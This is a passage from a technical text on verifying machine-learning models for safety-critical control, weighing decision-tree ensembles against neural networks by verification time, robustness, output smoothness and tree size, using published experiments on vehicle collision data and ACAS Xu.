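If proofs are valuable evidence, a developer might choose a type of model that makes them easier, and trees are the obvious candidate. Their splits compare stored numbers exactly, and a verifier can reproduce the few additions in an ensemble digit for digit. A person can read a small tree in full. If a developer compiles the trees into ordinary "if" statements, structural coverage also becomes somewhat informative again, because tests then have to reach every leaf. An ensemble of 25 trees of depth 10 has up to 25,600 leaves, and reaching all of them still leaves most combinations of paths untested.

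The advantage shrinks as the model grows, because a single tree is easy to verify in open loop but verifying an ensemble is NP-hard, as it is for a network. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani study ensembles because they accept that single trees may be too weak for demanding problems. A model that can be verified may also fail to satisfy the property. On the vehicle collision data, most of their ensembles were robust at fewer than half of the test samples, and Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles less robust than the other models they compared on handwritten digits. Being able to verify a model helps a developer discover such failures, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

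Training for robustness can make verification slower. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added 25 noisy copies of every vehicle sample to the training data and retrained the forests. The table shows the results for 25 trees.

| Depth | Training data | Accuracy | Robust | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | original | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| 10 | with noise | 89.1% | 60.0% | 904 s |
| 20 | original | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |
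| 20 | with noise | 93.7% | 32.7% | 53,387 s |

Training the deeper forest on noisy data raised its robustness by three percentage points but increased verification time twentyfold, to almost 15 hours. Verification took longer because the noisy data produced trees with fewer short branches and therefore more path combinations.

The table also shows why it is risky to choose a model on its verification results alone. With the original data, the shallower forest is faster to verify and much more robust, but it misclassifies 300 of the 3,000 test samples, compared with 165 for the deeper one. Which forest is safer depends on which errors lead to collisions, and neither percentage measures that.

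Trees have a further disadvantage when they issue continuous commands, because their output changes in steps. For example, a tree might control the plant $x' = x + u$ by commanding $0.5$ if $x \le 0$ and $-0.5$ otherwise. Starting from $0.1$, the state alternates between $0.1$ and $-0.4$ forever. A verifier can prove that the state stays within $[-0.5, 0.5]$, but the command reverses every period, which would wear out an actuator. The linear policy $u = -0.5x$ brings the state smoothly to zero.

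Finer steps reduce the problem but can require very large trees. Suppose a command is a weighted sum of five inputs, each of which can change it by 0.2, and the tree must stay within 0.01 of the correct value. The command may then vary by at most 0.02 within a leaf, so the largest leaf covers a fiftieth of each input's range. A single tree therefore needs at least $50^5$ leaves, or about 312 million, while an ensemble can use one tree per input, each with 50 leaves, for a total of 250. A ReLU network can represent the sum exactly with a few neurons. This objection does not apply to advisory systems such as ACAS Xu, which output one of a few discrete choices whatever model they use.

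Experiments that verify both kinds of model on the same task would be better evidence than these general arguments. In one, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a network to play Pong and extracted a decision tree from it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani report that an ordinary constraint solver verified the tree within seconds and that the tree was much easier to verify than the network. This supports extracting trees for simple control tasks, but the comparison is with the network verifiers available in 2018. The vehicle collision study did not verify a network alongside the trees, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noted that the field had no established benchmark for comparing models on both accuracy and safety requirements.

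Network verification has improved so much since then that the case for trees is now weaker for components with a few numerical inputs, where it used to be strongest. The best tools now decide every ACAS Xu instance. For such components, a developer can often verify either kind of model and choose by accuracy, smoothness and the cost of qualifying the tools. Trees do not make verification feasible for images, since VoTE could not list the equivalence classes of five trees trained to recognize digits. The clearest remaining advantage of trees is that a small, simple verifier can reproduce the deployed program's arithmetic exactly, which matters most for the software levels at which regulators will examine the verifier too.
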